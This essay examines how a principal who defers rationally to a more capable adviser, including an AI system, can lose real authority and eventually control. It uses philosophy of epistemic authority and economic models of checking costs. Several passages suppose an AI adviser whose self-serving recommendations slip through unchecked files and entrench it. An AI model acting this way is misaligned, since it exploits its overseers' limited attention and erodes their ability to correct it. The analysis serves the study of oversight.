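# Rational deference to a more capable adviser as a route to lost control

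## What is rational deference, and how could it cost someone control?

Rational deference means acting on a better-informed party's advice without examining it, when the likely benefit of examining it doesn't justify the effort. Ministers defer this way to civil servants, company boards to executives, patients to doctors, and a growing number of people to AI systems that draft plans and recommend actions. The practice is old and mostly works well. A recurring question in political theory, economics and the study of AI oversight is whether a person who defers only for good reasons can still end up with someone else in charge, or in a position she cannot get out of, without having made a mistake.

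### An official with twenty hours

Suppose an official receives 200 recommendations a week from an adviser on permits, grants and contracts, and has to approve or reject each one. The adviser is right 95% of the time, meaning that she would approve 95% of the recommendations if she studied them fully. A full check takes an hour and she has 20 hours a week for checking, so she can check a tenth of them. About ten recommendations each week are bad. If she can't tell them from the rest without a full check, she will catch one of them on average.

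That leaves 180 recommendations, of which she expects 171 to be good and nine bad. If she rejects everything she has not checked, she avoids nine bad decisions and loses 171 good ones. Approving them all is better unless a bad approval does more than 19 times as much harm as a good approval does good. She could go by her own quick impression, but that would help only if it were usually right when it conflicted with the adviser's recommendation. With an adviser this reliable, it probably isn't, so she signs all 180 without reading them.

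The principal is the person or body with the right to decide, on whose behalf someone gives advice. Here, that is the official. The adviser is the better-informed party, human or AI, that frames the decision and recommends an option. Checking is spending time or effort to find out whether a recommendation serves the principal. Here, it takes an hour of the official's attention, which she could have spent on something else.

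Deference means acting on a recommendation without examining its merits oneself, as the official does with the 180. The idea goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) described accepting authority as letting another person's decision guide one's behaviour "without independently examining the merits of that decision". He pointed out that a superior can accept a subordinate's authority in this sense, as when an executive takes his secretary's recommendation about file cabinets without going over it again. He also thought that people accept authority only within limits, which he called the "zone of acceptance". The official has limits too, and would spend her full hour on a recommendation to abolish her own department.

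Framing, the adviser's account of what the problem is and which considerations are relevant, is harder to see. Suppose one recommendation compares repairing an ageing bridge with replacing it. The official can spend her hour confirming that replacement is cheaper over thirty years and never learn that a ferry would have done the job for less. She did check the comparison, but she took the adviser's two options as given, and checking the choice of options would have taken longer than an hour. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that when organisations buy AI systems for decision support, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off.

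Congruence is the degree to which the adviser's preferred option also serves the principal. An adviser with a 95% record might want exactly what the official wants and sometimes make mistakes. Or it might never make mistakes but, in one case in twenty, recommend what suits itself, such as a contract for a favoured firm. The official sees the same number of bad recommendations either way. The nine that get through each week favour no particular interest if they are honest mistakes, but if the adviser is self-interested, they all serve its interests, and after a year there are about 470 of them.

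### Who decides, and who can undo it

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide or overrule, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. A person can have either without the other. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model on this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. The official has formal authority over all 200 recommendations and real authority over roughly the 20 she checks.

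Capture means that an adviser whose aims differ from the principal's holds real authority while the principal keeps formal authority. The self-interested expert has captured the office. The honest bungler settles just as many cases, but it hasn't captured the office because it is trying to settle them the principal's way.

Loss of control is a state in which the principal could not change the outcome without unacceptable losses, even if she decided to. A captured official may still be far from this state. If she reads through the year's contracts, sees that too many went to the favoured firm, and dismisses the adviser, she can run her office herself again. But she might not discover the pattern until several years later, when the contracts run for decades, only the adviser knows how the files fit together, and the staff who used to make the checks have left. She could still dismiss the adviser,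 but the permits would stop, the contracts would stand, and getting her office back would involve losses she could not accept.

Capture and lost control can each occur without the other. An adviser who shares all her aims can become just as hard to remove, and she has then lost control without capture. Aghion and Tirole use "loss of control" differently, to mean a principal's reduced influence over which projects go ahead. In their model, a principal with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's decision, so this is closer to capture.

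The worry itself is much older than AI. The German sociologist Max Weber treated it in his account of bureaucracy, which his wife Marianne published after his death, in 1921/22. Weber (1968), in *Economy and Society*, held that the political "master" always stands towards the trained official as a dilettante towards an expert. It made no difference to him whether the master was a people armed with referendums, an elected parliament or a hereditary king. An absolute monarch was in some ways the worst placed of all, since he depended on his officials alone for information. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. (Weber was describing what Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, call an ideal type, a model of the fully developed thing, so his "always" is a claim about the model before it is a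 claim about any particular ministry.)

Weber also denied that being indispensable is enough to confer power. Slave economies could not do without their slaves, yet the slaves did not rule. Once a bureaucracy exists, he wrote, the people it rules cannot do without it, and if it stops working, improvised substitutes can hardly master the resulting chaos. That dependence is close to loss of control, but a bureaucracy that nobody can remove may still serve whoever takes charge of it. When Bismarck resigned, the ministers he had reduced to dependence went on administering as if little had happened, and an occupying army needs to replace only the top officials.

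Weber's officials, however, increase their own power by keeping secrets and resisting parliament's attempts to gain expert knowledge of its own. The official's adviser would not need to do either. Everything it knows could be in a file open to her, but each page would take her an hour to work through.

### The argument in six steps

The claim that a principal can lose control of decisions without making a mistake depends on what counts as a mistake. Here, a choice is sound, and so not a mistake even if it turns out badly, when no other available option had a better expected result by the principal's own standards, given what she knew and what it would have taken to learn more.

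1. Attention is scarce. The official has 20 hours for 200 hours' worth of checks. Simon gave the general point its best-known wording in 1971, in a line that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." How tightly the limit binds depends on the price of a check, and so on how much checking is worth its cost.

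2. The adviser is usually right, and more often right than the principal would be by herself. A good record is a reason to listen. Whether it also makes it reasonable to let an expert's judgement replace one's own is a separate matter, which philosophers dispute.

3. So most advice should go unchecked. Checking all of it would take ten officials, and would cancel much of the benefit of having an adviser. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same observation about machines: the more automated a process, the less its supervisor can monitor without defeating the purpose of automating it. Here too the test is what a further hour of checking would buy.

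4. So the adviser in effect decides. The official signs, but for nine recommendations in ten the outcome is whatever the adviser put in front of her. One could object that she chose the adviser and chose to rely on it, and that this is deciding too. The step therefore turns on who really decides when a principal approves what she has not examined.

5. If the adviser's aims differ from hers, its aims prevail wherever she does not look. Were she to notice soon, they would prevail only briefly, so a good deal hangs on why a principal might never discover that her trust is misplaced.

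6. No step was a mistake. As a claim about actual people this could be false, since they may defer to AI from bias and not for reasons like the official's. It also invites a blunt reply. If every choice was the best one available, in what sense has she lost anything?

The fifth step can hold without any scheming by the adviser, because a piece of software's "aims" can simply be the pattern in what it recommends. Park looked for such a pattern by giving language models business decisions and having them rank stakeholders by priority. For Meta's Llama, he compared versions from before and after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor tunes a model towards goals such as safety and honesty. The training changed whose interests the model put first and made it less likely to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. A company that buys such a system gets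 priorities that it did not choose and cannot retrain. Park's evidence for closed commercial models is indirect because he had no earlier versions to compare, but they were about as rigid as the tuned Llama or more so. These findings show how an adviser's aims can differ from the buyer's without anyone lying, though they do not show that the vendor's priorities are worse.

The six premises lead only to capture. Showing that the principal loses control requires the further claim that sound choices made one at a time can add up to a position the principal cannot reverse. Premises about a single week's recommendations cannot establish this, because any one week's approvals may be easy to undo. Even if all six premises hold, some kinds of human oversight might still work if they make recommendations easier to check or change the adviser's reasons for recommending what it does.

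### Why the usual explanation leads to different remedies

Most writing on why people fail to supervise machines attributes the failure to a flaw in the supervisor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and links it to the human preference for mental shortcuts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that definitions of overreliance agree that it is typically unintentional, comes from misplaced trust or expectations, and produces measurable failures of judgement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that users who must approve one prompt after another tire and stop paying attention to what they approve, and that long use of AI weakens the skills supervision requires. Other accounts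 blame the machine, which may give a misleading report of what it did.

The official fits none of these descriptions. She intends to defer, her trust matches the adviser's record exactly, and nobody has told her anything false. She may also be tired, and a real office could suffer from both fatigue and rational deference. But the two problems need different remedies, and the example is simple enough to show how much the remedies differ.

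Suppose first that she really is careless, and misses half of the bad recommendations among the 20 she checks. Training that made her perfectly attentive would raise her catch from one every two weeks to one a week. Nine a week would still get through, because they are in files she never opens. Teaching her to distrust the adviser would do harm if it led her to reject everything she had not read, including 171 good recommendations a week.

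A common proposal is to add friction, meaning deliberate interruptions that make a user stop and think. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends some friction to counter what it calls a "zone of indifference", in which people let decisions pass without scrutiny, but also warns that overseers who receive too many requests to verify will start approving by rule of thumb. If the official paused for two minutes before each of 200 approvals, she would lose six hours and forty minutes, a third of her checking time. She would make about 13 full checks instead of 20, and would catch fewer bad recommendations than before unless she also caught some during the pauses.

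Halving the time each check takes does more. At half an hour each, she makes 40 checks and catches two bad recommendations a week, with no improvement in her character. Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would shorten checks, particularly interfaces that keep a supervisor aware of what the system is doing, since someone who already knows the situation needs less time to examine it. Their point about fading skills also applies to the careful official. If years of justified deference leave her so out of practice that a one-hour check takes two hours, she would be right, by the same reasoning, to make only ten a week.

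*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes a position between these diagnoses. It treats deference to an AI system as justifiable, but keeps checkpoints where people re-evaluate and step in if evidence emerges that the system is mistaken or working outside its domain. These checkpoints suit errors with obvious results, such as a permit for a building that later collapses. The favoured firm's contracts may produce no such evidence, because the bridges are sound and the only harm is that they cost too much.

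## Is it reasonable to let an expert's judgement replace one's own?

The official in the example signs files without reading them because she doesn't have time. Some philosophers go further and argue that even if she had formed her own opinion on every file, she should set it aside where the adviser knows the subject much better than she does.

### Trusting the person who has the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig noted that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A layperson in this position has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for the claim. Her reasons concern the expert and are not direct evidence that smoking causes cancer. Hardwig held that her belief can be rational even if she is unable to carry out the research, judge it, or even follow it. Otherwise, he argued,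 most beliefs in a complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics article with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one of the groups analysing the data spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article.

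Hardwig accepted that he could learn enough to check some experts, but thought that if he tried to check them all he would end up with crude and untested beliefs. So a layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge them, and the layperson may have to give up an objection that still looks sound to her.

Hardwig accepted, however, that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thought such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for the expert's peers, who can test the arguments themselves and will catch a cheat. The official can therefore rationally refuse a self-interested adviser, but only if she suspects that it is self-interested.

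### Replacing reasons instead of adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a general account of when one person should follow another in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under his normal justification thesis, which *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes, someone normally has authority over you if you would better comply with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by acting on those reasons directly. Under his pre-emption thesis, the directive replaces those reasons, so you do not weigh it alongside them.

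Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the first thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. The official might do better by following her adviser, but that does not give the adviser a right to her obedience. This objection matters little here, because the adviser claims no such right. The official can keep all the formal authority and still have Raz's reason to follow its recommendations.

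Linda Zagzebski applied both theses to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, I am justified in adopting your belief if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out myself. (She also allows a second test, whether the belief would survive my own careful reflection.) Your belief then replaces my reasons, and I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if you had. I don't forget what I knew, which Jennifer Lackey illustrates in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't count it as a reason either way.

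*Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that an authority's word pre-empts other reasons for belief, but argues that Raz's justification for political authority does not explain why it is rational to believe something on authority.

### What it costs to overrule a better judge

Suppose the official forms a quick view of all 200 files and is right 70% of the time, while the adviser is right 95% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about 64 files, and the adviser will be right about 57 of those. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will make the same 60 mistakes a week that she would make alone, compared with ten if she always defers.

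If she compromises by overruling the adviser only in the half of the disagreements where she feels most strongly, she will still make about 35 mistakes, unless she is more likely to be right when she feels strongly. Raz made this argument in general terms, in a passage that Lackey quotes. If I merely give the authority's view some extra weight, I go on making mistakes at my own rate in the cases where I still contradict it. Zagzebski supports him with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. When the green light comes on 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time.

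The argument fails where the official can identify in advance a group of files that she judges better than the adviser does. For yes-or-no decisions, following her own view on a group of files changes the share of right decisions in that group by her accuracy there minus the adviser's. Suppose 20 files concern the district where she grew up, and she is right about 99% of them. If she follows her own view on those files and defers on the rest, her expected mistakes fall from 10 to 9.2. But if she has overestimated her knowledge and is right about only 70% of the 20, they rise to 15.

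Even without overruling the adviser, she can use her quick view to choose which files to check. If her mistakes are independent of the adviser's, the 64 files they disagree about contain seven of the week's ten bad recommendations. By spending her 20 hours of checking on those files alone, she would catch about two bad recommendations a week instead of one, ignoring the time it takes to glance at 200 files. The disagreements would be much less informative if she had learned the job from the adviser and shared its blind spots. So the arithmetic supports deferring to the adviser's recommendations, but it gives her no reason to ignore her own doubts when she chooses what to check.

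### What a deferring person can still notice

Lackey objects to pre-emption mainly because it removes the means of noticing when an authority has gone wrong. Zagzebski replies that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour loses his authority, because the patient trusts her own belief about the pills more than she trusts him. Lackey answers that the prescription looks absurd only when the patient weighs it against everything else she knows, which pre-emption rules out. Members of a cult may never find their leader's claims absurd, because he taught them the standards they judge by. Lackey also argues that someone who finally rejects an authority she relied on is left with very little to go on, because she had no need to gather evidence of her own. An official who dismisses an adviser is in a similar position if nobody else understands the files.

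In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey made the objection harder to answer. Her main example is Larry Nassar, the doctor of the US women's gymnastics team, who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women. Suppose a patient objects and the doctor assures her that the procedure is standard. Medical standards are within his expertise, so pre-emption seems to require her to disregard her own reasons for doubt and believe him.

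Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, replies that such a doctor is not a genuine authority. He is competent, but he systematically deceives his patients, and a genuine authority's competence must reliably show in how they treat the people who depend on them. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, points out that pre-emption applies to what an expert believes, and the doctor does not believe what he is telling his patient. A patient who has already seen him behave wrongly has good reason to doubt his sincerity. Both replies defend the principle by denying that it applies to the predatory doctor. This helps the patient only if she can tell that it doesn't apply to him, and he is doing his best to prevent that.

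Under a more modest version of the thesis, which Hexsel takes from Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, a layperson sets aside only the evidence that belongs to the expert's field, and only if she has no reason to think that the expert ignored it. The official could then consider that the adviser gains from a contract, because that is not a question of engineering. She could also consider a resident's letter suggesting a ferry if the adviser's comparison of bridges never mentioned one. But this version doesn't help her if she has no such letter and can't see that the adviser has anything to gain.

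Lackey would drop pre-emption and treat an expert's word as strong evidence to weigh with the rest, as jurors do when they hear experts from both sides. She suggests that people would do better to follow an authority except when they know, or are certain, that it is wrong. Hexsel doubts that laypeople can use such a rule, because they can rarely know that an expert is wrong and are often certain of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. For the official's 20 local files, the stakes are 0.8 fewer mistakes if she is right about her own knowledge and five more if she is wrong.

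With an adviser who is right 95% of the time, weighing and pre-emption would lead the official to the same decision on most files. Lackey notes that someone could give the authority's word so much weight that it always wins. Weighing seems the better policy where small doubts might add up, because they may eventually give the official grounds to suspect the adviser, but only if she keeps them in view.

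Weighing an expert's judgement also requires the expert to give reasons. Lackey describes an oncologist who has not seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying on the word of a reliable colleague. She may well know that it is true, but she cannot answer the patient's questions. The official would be in the same position if she rejected a permit on the adviser's recommendation and the applicant asked why.

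### How a novice could recognise an expert

All of this assumes that the layperson has found a real expert. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could choose between two people who disagree but both claim to be experts. The novice cannot use her own opinions about the subject, since she has none that she trusts. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence she might use instead.

A layperson faced with two experts who disagree can listen to them argue. She will not be able to judge the technical premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though a well-coached witness can give the same impression. She can also consider whether either expert's interests might bias them. Goldman cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable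 conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

A novice who checks an expert's credentials, or whether other experts agree with her, is still relying on experts, and Goldman shows that the number who agree can mislead. Suppose an expert is nine times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. Her endorsement should raise a novice's confidence from 50% to 90%. An equally good expert who reached the same view independently should raise it to almost 99%. But a disciple who would repeat the first expert's view whether or not it was true should leave it at 90%, and so should a hundred such disciples. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first expert when she is right than when she is wrong.

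Past success may be the best evidence of expertise, because anybody may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give today. Few people now can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such answers right can infer that this person knows something she does not. She can then place some trust in the people that expert trained. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", because a novice will only occasionally have such a record to consult.

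### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Recent papers consider whether this debate applies to AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* argues that some AI systems qualify as artificial epistemic authorities, because they are demonstrably reliable and better placed than their users to know. It treats authority as relative to the user and expertise as a fixed standard, so a system could be an authority for the official but not for an engineer. It then examines what it calls AI preemptionism, the view that such a system's outputs should replace the user's own reasons. The paper argues that the old objections to preemptionism apply more strongly to AI, because these systems are opaque and their authority is self-reinforcing.

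Others disagree about whether the label "authority" fits at all. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues against applying it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and reports that Hauswald would revise the standard definition to include them. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) holds that people do not usually see calculators or clocks as authorities, and that they adjust their trust in these tools through experience. It accepts that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a particular task if people understand its abilities and limits well enough.

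The official can leave the label undecided, because the calculation about the 64 disagreements uses only the adviser's record, whether the adviser is a person or a machine. Recognising a good adviser is harder. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that people see a system as more human and more knowledgeable, and defer to it more, when it displays its reasoning step by step. If so, an explanation is weaker evidence of expertise than Lackey or Goldman would want, since a language model can write a fluent explanation for a bad recommendation. Agreement from a second system may not help much either, if both systems learned from the same material and make the same mistakes.

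### Where the grounds for trust come from

Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that, under Raz's theory, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Placani criticises the theory over this condition, but something like it has to hold for the official. Under the philosophical case for deference, she may set aside her own opinion in favour of an adviser's, within the adviser's field, if she has good grounds to trust the adviser and no reason to suspect its motives.

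She cannot get those grounds from the adviser's own assurances. She could ask another expert, but Hardwig concedes that she would then just be relying on one more person. Eventually someone has to compare recommendations with results. The adviser's 95% accuracy was an assumption of the example. In a real office, someone would have to measure it by studying many recommendations in full, at an hour each.

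## How much checking is worth its cost?

Some of the official's files are worth an hour of her time, and most are not. To see which, let p be the share of the adviser's recommendations that are right, and c the attention cost of a check, meaning what the check costs her in time, effort or forgone work. Let d be the probability that a check finds and corrects an error if there is one, and L the loss from an error that gets through. A check prevents an expected loss of (1 − p)dL, so she should make it only if

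(1 − p)dL > c.

We can measure the harm from an error, L, in hours of her work, so an error with L = 25 is as bad as losing 25 hours. In the original example a full check revealed every bad recommendation, but suppose that an hour's check finds only four errors in five. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, a check is worth making when an error would do more than 25 hours of harm. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to 125 hours. If the adviser's work also becomes harder to judge, so that an hour's check finds only one error in five, the threshold is 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

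The rule assumes that she could do something else with the hour. If she could spend her 20 hours a week only on checking, she would go on using all of them however reliable the adviser became, and checking one file would only take time from checking another. But if the office finds that she catches a fifth as many errors as before in those 20 hours, it will probably give her other work.

### The risk that stays the same

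The same rule determines how much risk she accepts when she doesn't check. She skips the check when (1 − p)L is no more than c/d, so c/d is the largest expected loss she will tolerate on any one unchecked decision. This limit doesn't depend on the adviser's accuracy. If a check takes an hour and catches four out of five errors, she will tolerate an expected loss of up to 1.25 hours per unchecked decision, whether the adviser is right 95% or 99.9% of the time. If the check catches only one out of five, she will tolerate up to five hours.

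Many decisions fall well below this ceiling, and a better adviser does make those safer. If an error on a permit would waste ten hours, she leaves the permit unchecked with either adviser, but the expected loss is half an hour with the 95% adviser and six minutes with the 99% one.

For larger decisions, a more accurate adviser can lead to more mistakes getting through. Suppose she has 1,000 files, and an error on any of them would waste 100 hours. If the adviser is right 98% of the time, she checks every file and misses four of the 20 bad recommendations. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, she stops checking, and all ten bad recommendations get through. The public then suffers two and a half times as many mistakes, even though the adviser makes half as many. She is still right to stop, because checking would take 1,000 hours and save only 800 by preventing eight mistakes.

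*Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models the time that AI saves, makes a related prediction. A worker should stop checking only if the AI's error rate is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, a well-calibrated worker checks less when the AI improves, so the rate at which defects escape her does not fall. In a variant where she stops at the first defect she finds, the escape rate is 0.84% if the AI errs 2% of the time and 0.60% if it errs 30% of the time. These figures come from the paper's model, and nobody has yet measured them in an office.

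*Counting the Bandages* also points out that a worker has to estimate the error rate from drafts she has audited. The threshold rule is weak here because it counts only the error that a check might correct in the file at hand. A check also gives the official evidence about whether the adviser's 95% still holds, so an occasional check can be worthwhile even on a file that would not justify it alone. It is harder to say how much she could learn this way, particularly if the adviser adapts to being unchecked.

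There is some reason to expect d to fall as p rises. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so very accurate output can be harder to verify than mediocre output. It also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. The ceiling applies to each decision separately, so the total loss depends on the number of decisions. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

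The official could try to lower c by having a second AI system do the checking, but that system may miss the same errors as the adviser. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that more of the work can then look verified while errors become more correlated. Suppose the second system cuts a check from an hour to six minutes but finds only one error in ten. Then c/d is one hour, not much better than the 1.25 hours when she did the checking herself.

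### Paying for information by the question

So far we have assumed that she either does a full check or none. In practice she can skim a file, read only the budget, or phone one person. The theory of rational inattention, which covers this kind of choice, assumes that people weigh the value of information against the attention it requires when they choose how much to learn and about what.

The economist Christopher Sims introduced the idea of rational inattention to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) treats a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, in the sense engineers use for a telephone line. Even if everything she might want to know were freely available, she could act on only a little of it.

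The usual measure of how much information the official takes in is the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −ΣP log P over the possible states of the world. If a recommendation is equally likely to be good or bad, her uncertainty about it is one bit. If it is 95% likely to be good, her uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, and at 99% it is about 0.08. The cost of attention is λ times the amount by which she expects to reduce her uncertainty, where λ is the cost per unit of information. (The formulas below use natural logarithms, so the unit is a little larger than a bit.) Matějka and McKay explain that this cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would expect to ask if she chose them as well as possible.

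Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such a person chooses from a list of options. If option i is really worth v_i, she chooses it with probability

P_i(v) = P_i⁰ e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P_j⁰ e^(v_j/λ).

Here P_i⁰ is her average probability of choosing option i across all the situations she might be in, and it reflects what she believed before she looked. If information takes almost no effort to get, she nearly always picks the best option. As it takes more effort, she relies more on her prior beliefs and often chooses an option that looked good from the start, even when it is bad. Doubling all the payoffs has the same effect on her choices as halving λ, so she checks more carefully when more is at stake.

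### When the best amount of attention is none

Suppose the official's payoff is 1 for approving a good recommendation, −L for approving a bad one, and 0 for rejecting either. Let π be the probability that a recommendation is good. When should she approve every recommendation without checking it?

*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) gives the test and credits part of it to *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019). For each option, e^(v_i/λ) is divided by the denominator of the choice formula, and the result is averaged over the states of the world. This average must equal 1 for any option she sometimes chooses and cannot exceed 1 for any option she never chooses.

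If she approves everything, the denominator is e^(1/λ) when the recommendation is good and e^(−L/λ) when it is bad. The average for approving is exactly 1, as it should be. Rejecting pays 0, so its numerator is 1, and its average is π/e^(1/λ) + (1 − π)/e^(−L/λ). She should therefore never check if

πe^(−1/λ) + (1 − π)e^(L/λ) ≤ 1.

With L = 5, this holds when λ is at least about 2.53 if π = 0.95, or at least about 1.24 if π = 0.99. Above the cut-off she doesn't look at the file at all, because even the easiest first question isn't worth asking.

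With the entropy cost, the cut-off is roughly half as high for the 99% adviser as for the 95% one. Under the threshold rule, the same improvement divides the highest cost at which a check is worthwhile by five. The fall is smaller with the entropy cost because a better adviser leaves less uncertainty to remove, so a thorough check also costs less. The official's check, by contrast, takes an hour however good the adviser is.

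The formula also gives her behaviour when her attention is above zero. The table is for 200 recommendations, with L = 5 and λ = 2.

| Adviser right | Bad recommendations | Bad ones she approves | Good ones she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| 95% | 10 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 99% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With the 90% adviser she catches nearly three-quarters of the bad recommendations, and with the 95% adviser about a third. She approves slightly more bad ones in the second case but does better overall because she rejects far fewer good ones. With either adviser, 3.4% of what she approves is bad, because she investigates until she is 96.6% sure of a recommendation and then approves it. This threshold depends on λ and L but not on the adviser, and it plays the same part here as c/d did above. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, small changes in prior belief often leave the set of final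 beliefs unchanged in models of this kind. She stops investigating only when the adviser's reliability alone makes her 96.6% sure, and from then on any further improvement in the adviser does reduce the number of bad approvals.

The entropy cost may make the official's situation look better than it is, because it assumes that she can ask exactly the question she wants answered. Maćkowiak and colleagues contrast this with Sims's example of an oil prospector, who can find out whether there is oil only by drilling a test well. If the one fact that would expose a bad contract is somewhere in a 60-page annex, her position is closer to the prospector's, and the threshold rule describes it better. Maćkowiak and colleagues also conjecture that the theory fits repeated decisions better than new, quick, one-off ones, since people who make the same choice hundreds of times learn where to look.

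### When the person who checks works for someone else

The official in these calculations bears both the cost of checking and the loss from errors. In most organisations, the person who checks an AI system's work is an employee, who spends her own effort on checking but suffers only part of the harm from errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) examines how much such a worker will check if she is perfectly rational and knows exactly how reliable the AI is.

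In their model, a worker can do a task by herself or give it to an AI system. If she gives it to the AI, she chooses how much effort, s, to spend verifying the output. If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. Let x be the probability that she delegates the task, w her own chance of success, a the AI's, and φ(s) the probability that her effort reveals an error. The task then succeeds with probability

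(1 − x)w + xa + x(1 − a)φ(s)w.

The terms stand for the worker succeeding alone, the AI succeeding, and the worker repairing the AI's failure. More effort reveals more errors, but each extra bit of effort helps less and is at least as burdensome as the one before. The worker gains from success, loses from failure, and bears the full burden of her effort. Her employer gains and loses more, and counts only a fraction of that burden as its own.

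Workers differ in how easily they can do the task and how well they can verify. For a given s, a worker's payoff is linear in x, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing. She therefore does the whole task herself, delegates it all and verifies, or delegates it all without verifying. A tiny change in her abilities or the AI's can move her abruptly from one of these to another.

Huang and colleagues use illustrative numbers in which the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12 and gives her effort 30% of the weight she does. If she cannot verify the AI's work at all, delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so she loses 1.4 on average. If she values the effort she saves at 2, she is still 0.6 better off delegating. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower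 success rate and gains 0.6 from her saved effort, so it is 2.0 worse off.

If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the employer's loss on the worker who was already delegating shrinks from 2.0 to 0.7. But a colleague for whom the task takes effort worth only 1 may now do worse work. She used to do the task herself, because delegating would have meant a loss of 1.4 for her. That loss is now 0.7, so she delegates, and her success rate drops from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find more generally that, in their example, a more capable AI enlarges the group of poor verifiers whose work gets worse.

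Learning to verify can also do harm at first. A worker who cannot verify, and whose own effort on the task is worth 1.2, does the task herself. As she gets better at verifying, she continues to do so until she reaches a certain level of skill, when she abruptly switches to delegating everything and verifying with an effort of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. She then finds only a quarter of the AI's errors, and her success rate falls from 75% to about 71.5%. The work she saves makes up for this, so she is no worse off, but her employer is worse off until she becomes a good deal more skilled.

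In this model, workers who verify well gain from AI, and some who were too slow to meet the employer's standard by themselves now meet it. Others lose, including people who were good at the task but are bad at judging someone else's work. These losses occur even when workers are unbiased. If workers also overestimate the AI, they delegate more and the harm spreads to more of them.

The loss comes entirely from the difference between what the worker and the employer want. If their interests coincided, the worker's best choice would also be the employer's, and access to AI could not make either worse off. The sudden switches between ways of working depend partly on the model being linear. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with the amount delegated, workers switched more gradually, though some still delegated too much.

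Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician from a radiology dataset covering 33 clinicians and 324 patient cases. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. On 38 cases, she was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 36.8% of the time. With its help she spent about a third less time per case. Her result resembles the model's bad outcome, but the difference in accuracy amounts to only two patients. The fitted model also implies that she should have ignored the AI and done the work herself. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model and do not claim that it tests the theory.

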